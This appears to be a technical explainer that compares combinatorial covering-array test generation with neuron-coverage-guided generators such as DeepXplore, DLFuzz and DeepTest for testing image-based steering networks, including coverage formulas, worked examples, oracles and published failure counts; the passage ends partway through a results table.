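# Comparing combinatorial and neuron-coverage-driven test generation for image-based neural networks

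## What is being compared when two test generators are compared?

An image-based neural network takes a picture as an array of pixel values and returns a prediction, such as an object's name or a steering angle. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions fit a large collection of example images. The rules that lead from pixels to prediction are contained in those weights rather than being written by a programmer, so a tester can learn very little from the source code about what the network will do with a new picture. The tester has to run pictures through the network and look at the results.

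A test generator is a program that produces new inputs intended to expose wrong behaviour in a neural network. One family of generators picks combinations of image changes so that every small combination occurs in at least one test. Another searches for images that activate neurons (the network's individual computing units) that no earlier test activated. Work on this kind of coverage goes back to 2017, and Guo, Tao and colleagues collected 89 papers on it up to April 2025 in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

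Testers generate images because they don't have enough real ones. They usually test a network by holding back some labelled images from training and counting how often the network classifies them correctly. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that large, representative test sets with correct labels are often infeasible or very laborious to obtain. Rare situations are the most likely to be missing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, cite a Tesla that crashed into a white trailer because its autopilot did not recognise the trailer against a bright sky, a case missing from the company's test set.

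Making more images is easy because a network accepts any array of the right shape, but making images whose results are meaningful is difficult. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network trained to name animals will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car, as Riccio and Tonella point out.

The example from here on is a steering network, which receives a frame from a camera behind a car's windscreen and predicts a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. Its developers divide the angle by 25 to get a number between −1 and +1, so a difference of 0.1 is 2.5 degrees. Teams built several such networks for a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company, and researchers have used them to test both families of generators. The networks are small. Rambo, for example, has 18,899 neurons.

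### The four parts of a generator

Most test generators start from seed images, which are real images with a known label or prediction. They then apply transformations, which are image operations with a set strength, such as a rotation by 6 degrees. Riccio and Tonella describe two other sources of images. One is a generative model, which learns from many pictures how to produce new ones from a short list of coordinates. The other is a hand-built model of the subject, which stores a handwritten digit, for example, as curves whose control points the tool can move. All three methods produce synthetic images.

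The two families differ in how they choose which image to make next. DeepTest, built by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), applies pairs of transformations at random strengths, keeps a new image if it activates additional neurons, and prioritizes the transformations that worked. The generator Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues describe in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* first draws up a table in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. It then makes one image per row, without using any information about neurons.

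The next part is a validity check, which should remove images that no person could label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drop any single setting that shifts a network's predicted angle by more than 0.1. This check also removes settings that produce valid images the network handles badly. The last part is the oracle, the rule for deciding whether the network's output on a test is wrong.

DeepTest and the combinatorial generator apply the same seven kinds of transformation, at nearly the same strengths, to frames from the same driving data. They differ in their rule for choosing tests, their validity check and details of the oracle. If one reports more wrong steering angles, the rule for choosing tests is only one possible explanation.

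### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program's code their tests execute. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring how many neurons the tests activate instead.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Write *N* for the set of neurons, *T* for the set of test images, out(*n*, *x*) for the output of neuron *n* on image *x*, and *h* for the threshold. Then

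$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{\, n \in N : out(n,x) > h \ \text{for at least one}\ x \in T \,\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula printed by Pei and colleagues has "for all" where the one here has "for at least one". Their prose supports "for at least one", since it describes counting the unique neurons that a set of inputs activates. *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing networks for robustness, uses the same reading.

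A made-up network with ten neurons shows the calculation. Image A is a seed, B is a brighter copy of it, and C is a copy rotated by 6 degrees. The threshold is 0.2, the value used in DeepTest.

| Image | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 | n7 | n8 | n9 | n10 | Neurons above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5 |
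| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |

Individually, the images cover 40%, 50% and 40% of the network. Cumulative coverage is the neuron coverage of the whole set of images, counting each neuron once. Image A covers n1 to n4, image B adds n5 and n6 to reach 60%, and image C adds only n7, for a total of 7 out of 10 neurons, or 70%. Under the "for all" reading, only n1 and n4 would count, so coverage would be 20%, and adding tests could never raise it.

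The result depends heavily on the threshold. The same three images cover 90% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 40% at 0.5. Two published coverage figures are comparable only if both studies used the same threshold and the same way of reading a neuron's output. In a convolutional layer, for instance, a "neuron" is a small filter that slides across the image and produces a grid of numbers. Tian and colleagues average the grid to get one value, and scale outputs relative to the rest of the layer before applying the threshold.

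### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial coverage is measured on the tests themselves, without looking inside the network. Suppose a tester varies four parameters of a road image (brightness, contrast, rotation and blur), with three settings each. Testing every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 images per seed image, but nine are enough to include every pair of settings from two different parameters at least once.

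T-way coverage is the share of all value combinations of any *t* parameters that occur in at least one test. With *t* = 2, four parameters form six pairs of parameters, and each pair of parameters has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of settings, which makes 54 combinations in all. One image contains six of them. Nine images can therefore cover all 54 only if no combination ever repeats, and fewer than nine can never suffice. A table that does it appears in NIST's *Three-level, mixed-level and fractional factorial designs*, a page of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Here it is with strengths from the driving experiments filled in:

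| Test | Brightness added | Contrast factor | Rotation | Blur window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 3° | 3×3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.4 | 6° | 4×4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.6 | 9° | 5×5 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.2 | 6° | 5×5 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 9° | 3×3 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.6 | 3° | 4×4 |
| 7 | 30 | 1.2 | 9° | 4×4 |
| 8 | 30 | 1.4 | 3° | 5×5 |
| 9 | 30 | 1.6 | 6° | 3×3 |

Any two columns of the table contain all nine combinations of their settings. Test 7, for example, combines a rotation of 9° with a 4×4 blur. A table of tests in which every *t*-way combination of parameter values occurs at least once is called a covering array. In this one, each pair occurs exactly once, but most covering arrays contain some repeats. Without test 9, the 2-way coverage would fall to 48/54, or 89%.

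Coverage is much lower for triples than for pairs. Four parameters with three settings each have 108 three-way combinations, and the nine tests contain 36 of them, so 3-way coverage is one third. If the network fails only when the image is very bright, high in contrast and rotated by 9° at once, these nine tests will miss the failure.

The method thus assumes that most failures need only a few interacting factors. There is decent evidence for this in conventional software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that 67% of failures in a distributed database at NASA needed only one parameter value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. No failure in the other systems they studied needed more than six. They also warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

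Whether this carries over to neural networks is less clear. In ordinary code, an interaction usually has a visible cause, such as a faulty line that runs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A combinatorial testing tutorial from SBA Research (2019) observes that faults in untested software seem to follow roughly the same distribution over *t* as the branching conditions in code. A network's learned rules have no such branches. Brightness, contrast and rotation all alter the same pixels, and their effects mix through every later layer. A few factors may still dominate, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for which their experiments offer "initial support".

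### Deciding that an output is wrong

Nobody knows the exact correct steering angle for a road image that a program has brightened and rotated. Asking people to label every synthetic image would bring back the manual work that generators are supposed to avoid. Two substitutes for these labels are common.

One is to require that the output stay close to the output or label of the seed image. The reasoning is that a little fog or a small rotation should not change how a car steers. Tian and colleagues compare the prediction on the synthetic image, θ<sub>t</sub>, with the human driver's angle for the seed, θ̂, and accept it if

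$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

where MSE<sub>orig</sub> is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images and λ sets the tolerance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare it with the network's own prediction on the seed, and allow a gap of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. These rules can disagree about the same image. Say the driver steered at 0.10, the network predicts 0.02 on the seed and 0.27 on the synthetic image, its mean squared error is 0.01 and λ is 4. The squared distance from the driver is 0.029, below the limit of 0.04, so DeepTest's rule accepts the output. The distance from the seed prediction is 0.25, which counts as wrong at a tolerance of 0.2.

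The other substitute is to run several networks built for the same task and look for disagreement, as Pei and colleagues did with groups of three. This works even when a transformation may have changed the right answer, because the check does not refer to the seed. However, it misses any mistake that all the networks make, and when they disagree, it does not identify which one is wrong.

The disagreement oracle is also harder to apply to steering angles, because networks that predict a continuous number never agree exactly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues count a test as inconsistent if the gap between the highest and lowest prediction exceeds a tolerance. For one of their seed images, the three networks predict about −0.83, −0.76 and −0.62 before any transformation. That gap is 0.21, so the original image would already count as inconsistent at tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the disagreements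 on its synthetic copies were presumably not caused by the transformations. The choice of tolerance alone can also make a set of tests look excellent or worthless. For another seed image, 91 of 126 tests were inconsistent at a tolerance of 0.1, but only 3 were at 0.3.

### Failures, faults and usable images

A failure is one test on which the oracle judges the output wrong, and a fault is an underlying cause that may produce many failures. Kuhn and colleagues define a software fault as a difference between an incorrect program and a correct one, which a programmer can in principle find and repair. A network has no equivalent line of code to repair, so a tester has to infer the cause, for instance that hardly any training images showed a low sun. If one tool produces 300 failures that all come from glare, and another produces 20 that come from glare, tilt and blur, the second tool has found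 more faults. Pei and colleagues warned that a search for disagreements alone might find only "different manifestations of the same underlying root cause".

Some failures should not count, such as those on an unrecognisable smear, which reveal little about how the network behaves on the road. An image is valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the network's intended domain. Validity is separate from realism, which is whether the image could plausibly have come from the camera in use. A garishly recoloured dog is unrealistic but valid, because it is still recognisable as a dog. Label preservation means that the synthetic image has the same correct answer as its seed. A road scene rotated by 30 degrees may be recognisable but require a different steering angle. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) measures validity and label preservation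 separately.

A comparison of two generators should separate which tool scores higher from which finds more real faults. Scores are easy to compute, and each family of generators has one that suits it. A complete covering array reaches 100% *t*-way coverage by construction, and a search that keeps only images that activate new neurons tends to do well on neuron coverage. Failure counts are scores too, because they depend on the oracle and its tolerance. Comparing how many real faults the tools find requires valid images, correct labels and a way to group failures by cause. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported inconsistent outputs and neuron coverage for their tests, and left the correlation between neuron coverage and fault detection to future work.

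## How does a generator driven by neuron coverage make its images?

A generator driven by neuron coverage repeatedly changes an image, feeds the result to the network, and checks whether any neuron has crossed the activation threshold for the first time. The images it produces depend on how the tool's builders define crossing, which involves several choices that a single coverage percentage doesn't show.

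### From a neuron's output to a coverage figure

Layers of the same network often produce numbers in different ranges, so one threshold does not suit them all. Pei and colleagues deal with this by rescaling. For a given image, they take the smallest and largest output in a layer and stretch everything in between onto the range from 0 to 1:

$$scaled(n,x) = \frac{out(n,x) - \min_m out(m,x)}{\max_m out(m,x) - \min_m out(m,x)}$$

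Here *m* runs over all neurons in the same layer as *n*, so the strongest neuron in a layer scores 1 and the weakest scores 0 for every image. A neuron can also drop below the threshold even though its output stays the same. For example, in a layer with outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the second output scales to 0.25, which is above a threshold of 0.2. If another image raises the third output to 2.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the second output scales to 0.1 and falls below the threshold.

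Tian and colleagues average a convolutional filter's grid to one number, which favours filters that respond everywhere over filters that respond in one spot. Before any scaling, a 3×3 grid with one cell at 0.9 and the rest at 0 averages 0.1, while a grid with 0.25 in every cell averages 0.25. A filter that has detected a small, distant object may therefore count as inactive.

Recurrent layers feed their own output back in as input, so counting their neurons requires another decision. Chauffeur, one of the three Udacity networks in the DeepTest experiments, has a recurrent part that works on features from the previous 100 frames. Tian and colleagues unroll it, writing the loop out as a sequence of steps and treating each neuron at each step as a separate neuron. Single transformations added little coverage by this count, with a median gain over the seed image of between 0 and 2 neurons out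 of 513. Guo and colleagues argue that unrolling does not preserve the networks' recursive behaviour, and they list several measures that researchers have since designed for recurrent networks.

Testers also choose which layers count toward coverage. Pei and colleagues report 100% coverage on their driving networks in about 10 to 12 seconds, from 12 seed images. The 100% excludes the fully connected layers, because some neurons there are very hard to activate.

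Then there is the threshold. Tian and colleagues use 0.2 throughout, and Pei and colleagues use 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. Changing it can reverse a comparison. A set of tests covers a neuron as soon as one image does, so only the neuron's highest output over the whole set matters. Here are those highest outputs for two made-up test sets on a network with five neurons:

| | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | Coverage at 0.2 | Coverage at 0.5 |
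|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| Set Q | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |

Set P has higher coverage at an activation threshold of 0.2 and set Q has higher coverage at 0.5, because P activates many neurons weakly and Q activates fewer of them strongly. The definition of coverage gives no reason to prefer either set.

### Finer measures of activation

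Plain neuron coverage records one bit per neuron. *DeepGauge* (2018) proposes measures that use more of the output, and most later generators can use at least one of them as their guide. Run the training images through the network and note the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low<sub>n</sub> and high<sub>n</sub>. Cut the range between them into *k* equal sections. K-multisection coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

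$$KMNC(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{\, i : out(n,x) \in section_i(n) \ \text{for at least one}\ x \in T \,\}|}{k \cdot |N|}$$

It rewards variety within the range that the network knows from training. Boundary coverage rewards leaving that range. Let *U* be the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above high<sub>n</sub>, and *L* the set that at least one test pushes below low<sub>n</sub>. Strong activation coverage uses only the upper side:

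$$NBC(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|} \qquad\qquad SNAC(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Top-*k* coverage needs neither a threshold nor training data. It counts the neurons that have ever been among the *k* most active in their layer, so it rewards images that change which neurons dominate:

$$TKNC(T) = \frac{|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{l} top_k(x,l)|}{|N|}$$

where *l* runs over the layers and *k* is a separate setting from the number of sections above.

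For example, a neuron's training outputs ranged from 0 to 1, this range is divided into *k* = 4 sections, and three tests produce outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.3. The tests cover one of the four sections, because 0.1 and 0.2 fall in the same section and 1.3 is above the range. The 1.3 output covers one of the two outer regions used for boundary coverage and gives the neuron full strong activation coverage.

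The highest possible score on these measures can be below 100%. A single image puts each neuron into at most one section, so it can't score above 1/*k* on k-multisection coverage. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on ranking tests, observes that almost all single tests therefore have the same score, which makes the measure useless for ranking individual images. For boundary coverage, the limit comes from neurons that never output a negative number, which many networks use. If such a neuron already reached 0 during training, no test can push it below its lowest training value, so a network made only of these neurons cannot exceed 50%.

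Papers also use these names inconsistently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron as multisection-covered only if the tests hit all of its sections, and defines boundary coverage using only the upper limit. If the tests hit nine of a neuron's ten sections, the neuron counts as 90% covered under the DeepGauge definition but as uncovered under the survey's.

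A generator that pursues several coverage measures at once has to trade them off within a single image, since a neuron's output cannot lie both inside and outside its training range. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) treats k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage as conflicting goals, because more coverage of a neuron's main range comes with less coverage of its boundary. This conflict does not apply to a growing set of images, because cumulative coverage cannot fall as images are added.

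*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) criticizes all these measures because they divide continuous outputs into bins, so they cannot show how far apart the network's responses to two images are. It proposes measuring how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data instead.

### Following gradients: DeepXplore and DLFuzz

DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, changes pixels directly. It uses the gradient, which shows for each pixel how much a chosen output would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. DeepXplore keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

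It starts from a seed that all the networks under test put in the same class *c*. It picks one network *j* at random to be the dissenter, and one neuron *n* that no earlier test has activated. Then it changes the image *x* in small steps so as to increase

$$\sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where F<sub>i</sub>(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *i* assigns to class *c*, and f<sub>n</sub>(*x*) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms keep the other networks confident in the original class while pulling the dissenter away from it. The last term pushes the unused neuron towards its threshold.

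Suppose three networks each call a picture a car with probability 0.9 and the chosen neuron outputs 0. With λ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. Some steps later, two networks are at 0.8, the third, which the search is pushing to disagree, is at 0.3, and the neuron outputs 0.5. The objective is now 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.35. The neuron accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.45 increase, so in this example the search mostly increases disagreement between the networks.

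DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to guide its search and to determine when the run stops, but it keeps an image only when the network chosen to disagree makes a different prediction from the others. An image that activates ten new neurons does not enter the test set if all the networks still agree.

To keep the images plausible, Pei and colleagues also set limits on pixel changes that the formula doesn't show. They allow a change in lighting, one small rectangle that blocks part of the view, or several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. Apart from the example pictures, all their image experiments use the lighting rule alone. Under that rule, every pixel brightens or darkens by the same amount, and the average of the gradient's values for all the pixels determines which. Even so, 2,000 seeds gave 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three driving networks.

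Pei and colleagues tested whether the coverage term earns its place by switching it off (λ<sub>2</sub> = 0) and on (λ<sub>2</sub> = 1) in three runs on handwritten digits:

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on | Average distance from the seed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
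| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term raised coverage by a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues count this as a success because the images became more diverse, but they measure diversity as the summed pixel difference between an image and its seed. When only lighting may change, a larger difference means a larger change in brightness, which is weak evidence that the extra coverage exposed different kinds of mistakes.

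DeepXplore also needs several networks that perform the same task but are not too alike. When Pei and colleagues compared two small digit classifiers whose training data differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

*DLFuzz* (2018) does not need a second network. Its objective also has two parts: one pushes the image from the class the network originally predicted into another, and the other raises the outputs of selected neurons. The oracle compares the network's predictions for the seed and the changed image. This works only if both images have the same correct label, so DLFuzz keeps the change tiny. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes DLFuzz's perturbations as visibly indistinguishable from the original.

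DLFuzz also replaces the random choice of neuron with four heuristics. According to Guo and colleagues, these favour neurons that earlier tests activated often, neurons that earlier tests activated rarely, neurons with large weights, and neurons close to the threshold. DeepXplore moves on after one success, but DLFuzz keeps a list of intermediate images that added coverage and continues from them, so one original image can yield many failures. Such a failure shows that the network is sensitive to faint, calculated noise, which is a different weakness from making errors when there is rain or the camera is tilted.

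### DeepTest's search, step by step

DeepTest does not use gradients. It draws on ordinary image operations and relies on trial and error, with coverage as the test of success. Tian and colleagues print the procedure as their Algorithm 1:

1. Put all the seed images on a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the most recently added item.
2. Take the top image. Start an empty queue of promising transformations and set the count of failed tries to zero.
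3. If the queue contains a transformation, take the one at the front as T1. Otherwise pick T1 at random.
4. Pick a strength for T1 at random. Pick a second transformation, T2, and its strength at random too.
5. Apply both to the image and run the network on the result.
6. If the new image activates at least one neuron that no earlier image activated, add T1 and T2 to the queue, update the coverage record, save the image as a test, and put it on top of the stack.
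7. If it activates nothing new, discard it and add one to the count of failed tries.
8. Go back to step 3 until the failed tries reach a fixed limit, then to step 2. Stop when the stack is empty.

Suppose the top image is a straight road. The program rotates it by 6 degrees and adds 40 to the brightness, which activates two new neurons. It saves the changed image and queues rotation and brightness. On the next try, it takes rotation from the queue but draws a new strength, perhaps 21 degrees, and pairs it with a random blur. The queue stores the kinds of operation that worked but not their strengths. It also starts empty for each image, so no operations carry over from one road scene to the next.

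The generator puts each successful image back on the stack and uses it as the starting point for the next round, so transformations accumulate. An image that already has two transformations receives two more, bringing the total to four, and its successful descendants have six, then eight. The algorithm doesn't limit the total change, so if the search keeps succeeding, its images can drift far from the seed.

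The search must end because every saved image covers at least one neuron that no earlier image covered. The order of the seeds also matters, because the program works through one seed and all its descendants before it reaches the next seed on the stack, and by then the neurons that are easy to cover are already covered.

Coverage also influences which transformations the search favors. Tian and colleagues measured the median number of extra neurons that each transformation activated, compared with the seed, in Chauffeur's convolutional part. Rotation added 199, shear 168 and translation 147, while blur added 41 and scaling only 1. Rotation, shear and translation move the road within the frame and are also the most likely to change the correct steering angle. The order differs on Epoch, another of the three networks, where shear comes first with 167, followed by brightness with 113.

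### What the two modes covered

Tian and colleagues ran DeepTest in two modes. In the cumulative mode, they applied seven transformations, one at a time and at ten strengths each, to 100 seed images, without feedback from the network. This produced 100 × 7 × 10 = 7,000 images. In the guided mode, they ran Algorithm 1 on 100 seed images and obtained 254 images for Chauffeur's convolutional part, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, which consists of three subnetworks, S1 to S3. The table gives the number of neurons covered in each case.

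| Network (neurons) | Seeds only | Cumulative mode | Guided mode | Guided gain over seeds | Guided gain over cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur-CNN (1,427) | 658 (46%) | 1,065 (75%) | 1,250 (88%) | 90% | 17% |
| Epoch (2,500) | 621 (25%) | 1,034 (41%) | 1,266 (51%) | 104% | 22% |
| Rambo-S1 (1,625) | 710 (44%) | 929 (57%) | 1,043 (64%) | 47% | 12% |
| Rambo-S2 (3,801) | 1,146 (30%) | 2,210 (58%) | 2,676 (70%) | 134% | 21% |
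| Rambo-S3 (13,473) | 13,008 (97%) | 13,080 (97%) | 13,150 (98%) | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The gains in the last two columns are relative, so Epoch's 104% means that coverage doubled from a quarter of the network to a half. Rambo-S3 had little room to improve because its seeds already cover 97%. S3 also contains 71% of Rambo's neurons, so a single figure for all of Rambo would rise only from 79% to 89%, even though coverage of S2 more than doubled.

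A few hundred guided images covered more neurons than 7,000 unguided ones, but the guided count includes only the images that the search saved. The search also had to run the network on every image it discarded. Guided images also combine two or more transformations, while unguided images have just one. Random combinations without coverage feedback might have closed part of the gap, but neither mode tests that.

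Algorithm 1 does not use the steering angle. Tian and colleagues apply their oracle to the finished images, with a tolerance of λ times the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. Their headline counts use λ = 5, which is a generous limit if the reported errors are taken at face value. Rambo's error of 0.05 allows a squared distance of 0.25, which is 0.5 on the scaled range, or 12.5 degrees of steering. Epoch's error of 0.10 allows 17.7 degrees. Because the less accurate network gets the wider tolerance, a network with fewer failures under this oracle is not necessarily safer.

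At λ = 5, the guided images produced 820 failures across the three networks, 666 of them on Rambo. Tian and colleagues inspected the reported failures by hand and judged 46 of the guided ones to be false alarms. Tightening λ to 1 raises the guided count to 1,148, and loosening it to 10 still leaves 597. The count for single transformations falls much more steeply, from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, with the paper's filter for acceptable transformations held at one setting. So the guided failures tend to be large deviations. They may be serious mistakes, or they may come from images altered so heavily that the driver's original angle is no longer correct. The filter does not apply to guided images, so it does not remove such cases.

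### Generators since DeepTest

Guo and colleagues describe most later tools as versions of one loop, coverage-guided fuzzing. A fuzzer selects seed images, picks which to change next, changes them, runs the network, checks the output, and determines whether to keep the new image for further changes. DeepTest already had most of these parts, and later work has replaced them one at a time.

Some tools use a different test for novelty. TensorFuzz (2019) stores the activations of earlier images and keeps a new image if its activations are more than a set distance from the nearest stored ones. NeuraL Coverage (2023) measures how much each neuron's output varies over the test set and how the neurons in a layer vary together. It doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of sections, so it avoids the kind of reversal shown earlier with sets P and Q.

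Unlike Algorithm 1, some other generators limit how far an image may change. DeepHunter (2019) restricts both the number of pixels that change and the size of the change. Li and colleagues use a similar rule. If only a small share of the pixels has changed, those pixels may take any value. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a fixed fraction of the full range of pixel values. They also avoid rotation and other operations that move pixels, because these may make an image unrecognisable. They report that, with these limits, their search raised coverage by about 12% on VGG16, a large image classifier, and by about 40% on the much smaller LeNet networks.

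The search has also become more deliberate. DeepSmartFuzzer (2020) treats each change as a move in a game, choosing first a region of the image and then an operation, and explores the sequences of moves that have raised coverage so far. A few tools use generative models to make their changes. DeepWalk (2024) finds the seed's position in a model's latent space, the compact set of coordinates from which the model produces images, and takes steps from there in directions that have raised coverage. GENFUZZER (2023) uses a text-guided diffusion model to repaint parts of a picture and keeps the results that add coverage. Guo and colleagues consider this approach promising but underexplored, particularly the use of coverage to guide the changes.

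The networks under test have changed much less. Of the 89 papers in the survey, 64 use the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and 50 use LeNet, a network design from the 1990s. Only 25 use ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, appear rarely. The survey lists only one coverage measure specific to transformers, which is for text.

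*FuzzInsight* (2026) examines how generators choose which image to change next. It argues that common selection strategies can become biased towards some parent seeds and leave the potential of others unused, and that researchers have rarely measured this effect because they usually start from a random subset of seeds. Two tools with the same transformations and coverage measure may therefore produce different tests only because they select different parents.

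## How does a combinatorial generator make its images?

A combinatorial generator fixes its list of tests in advance, so the important choices are which parameters to vary and which values each may take. Some generators combine transformations of a seed image. Others combine properties of a scene, such as rain and time of day, and still others combine coordinates in the latent space of a generative model. All of them use a covering array, but they produce very different images and need different oracles.

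### Combining transformations

Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from 19 seed images. To choose them, they sort the 5,614 frames of the Udacity test set by steering angle into 20 groups, each 0.1 wide, and pick one frame at random from every group except Group 1, which is empty. Group 2 contains the sharpest left turns, Groups 10 and 11 nearly straight driving, and Group 20 the sharpest right turns. They test the networks Rambo, Chauffeur and Autumn, another entry in the Udacity competition.

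Every seed has 70 candidate settings, ten for each of seven kinds of transformation:

| Transformation | Ten values |
|---|---|
| Blur | four averaging, three Gaussian, two median and one bilateral filter |
| Brightness added | 10, 20, … 100 |
| Contrast factor | 1.2, 1.4, … 3.0 |
| Rotation | 3°, 6°, … 30° |
| Scale factor | 1.5, 2.0, … 6.0 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.1, 0.2, … 1.0 |
| Translation in both directions | 10, 20, … 100 |

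The generator then runs its validity filter, which drops any setting that shifts a predicted angle by more than 0.1. For the Group 2 seed, 48 of the 70 settings pass for Chauffeur, 57 for Rambo and 33 for Autumn, but only 28 pass for all three.

These 28 settings go into ACTS, a free tool that NIST distributes for building covering arrays. For pairwise coverage, ACTS starts with every combination of the first two parameters' values. It then adds the remaining parameters one at a time, creating extra tests for any pairs still missing. For the Group 2 seed, it produces 121 tests. A program then turns each test into an image with OpenCV, an open-source image library, always applying the operations in the order the table lists them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried other orders and found that they made little difference to the predictions.

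The test counts suggest that every parameter has a "no change" value, though the paper doesn't mention one. Covering every pair of values from two ten-value parameters takes at least 10 × 10 = 100 tests, and adding an eleventh value to each raises this to 11 × 11 = 121. Nine of the 19 seeds have 121 tests, and five more have 110, 55 or 33, which are also multiples of 11. All ten blur settings pass for 18 of the seeds, so a "no change" value would give blur 11 values. The counts would then fit if the parameter with the next most values had 11, 10, 5 or 3. Without a "no change" value, every test would apply every kind of transformation that has a passing setting, often all seven at once. Leaving some out alters the images less and makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause.

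The array needs far fewer images than testing every combination would. If the count of 121 comes from two parameters with ten passing settings each, the other five parameters have the remaining eight settings between them. Suppose three of them have two settings and two have one. Testing every combination would then take 11 × 11 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 13,068 images for this seed.

The filter leaves 50 settings for the Group 10 seed, where the road is nearly straight, but only 16 for the Group 20 seed, which shows the sharpest right turn. As a result, the straight road gets 121 tests and the sharpest right turn gets 33, although steering errors presumably matter most in sharp turns. The filter also does not simply remove the strongest distortions. Only five settings fail for every seed, and they include rotations by 24 and 27 degrees but not by 30 degrees, so the largest rotation must have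 passed for at least one seed.

All three networks use earlier frames as well as the current one. Rambo uses two earlier frames, Autumn uses four and Chauffeur uses 99. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not say whether they transformed those frames too. If they did not, Chauffeur received one altered frame after 99 normal ones, which is more like a brief camera glitch than a change in the weather.

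### Failures under the two oracles

Chandrasekaran and colleagues count failures with both kinds of oracle. When the oracle compares a network's prediction with its prediction on the seed, at a tolerance of 0.1, no setting that passed the filter can cause a failure alone. But the effects of two or more settings can add up to one. If a rotation shifts the prediction by 0.07 and a blur shifts it by 0.06 in the same direction, the total may be about 0.13, which exceeds the tolerance.

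Rambo is the most stable network under this oracle. At 0.1, Chandrasekaran and colleagues list eight seeds on which it has no failures, although they report a 96% pass rate for one of them, the Group 12 seed. Chauffeur fails 84% of the tests for that seed. Chauffeur fails more than half of the tests on seven seeds, and Autumn on six. At 0.2, Rambo passes every test on 16 seeds, while Chauffeur and Autumn each still fail more than a quarter of the tests on several.

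A stable prediction can be inaccurate. The driver's angle for the Group 2 seed is between −0.9 and −0.8, but Rambo predicts −0.62, which is off by at least 0.18, or 4.5 degrees. Autumn's prediction of −0.83 is inside the range. Rambo still passes more of this seed's tests than Autumn because the oracle only checks whether a prediction changes, so even a network that always predicted the same angle would pass every test.

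The other oracle, disagreement among the three networks, produces far more failures. Here are five of the seeds and the total for all 19:

| Seed | Tests | Failures at 0.1 | Failures at 0.2 | Failures at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 121 | 119 | 102 | 69 |
| Group 5 | 121 | 86 | 29 | 0 |
| Group 15 | 121 | 44 | 7 | 0 |
| Group 16 | 121 | 121 | 118 | 85 |
| Group 20 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 18 |
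| All 19 seeds | 2,046 | 1,732 (85%) | 1,186 (58%) | 662 (32%) |

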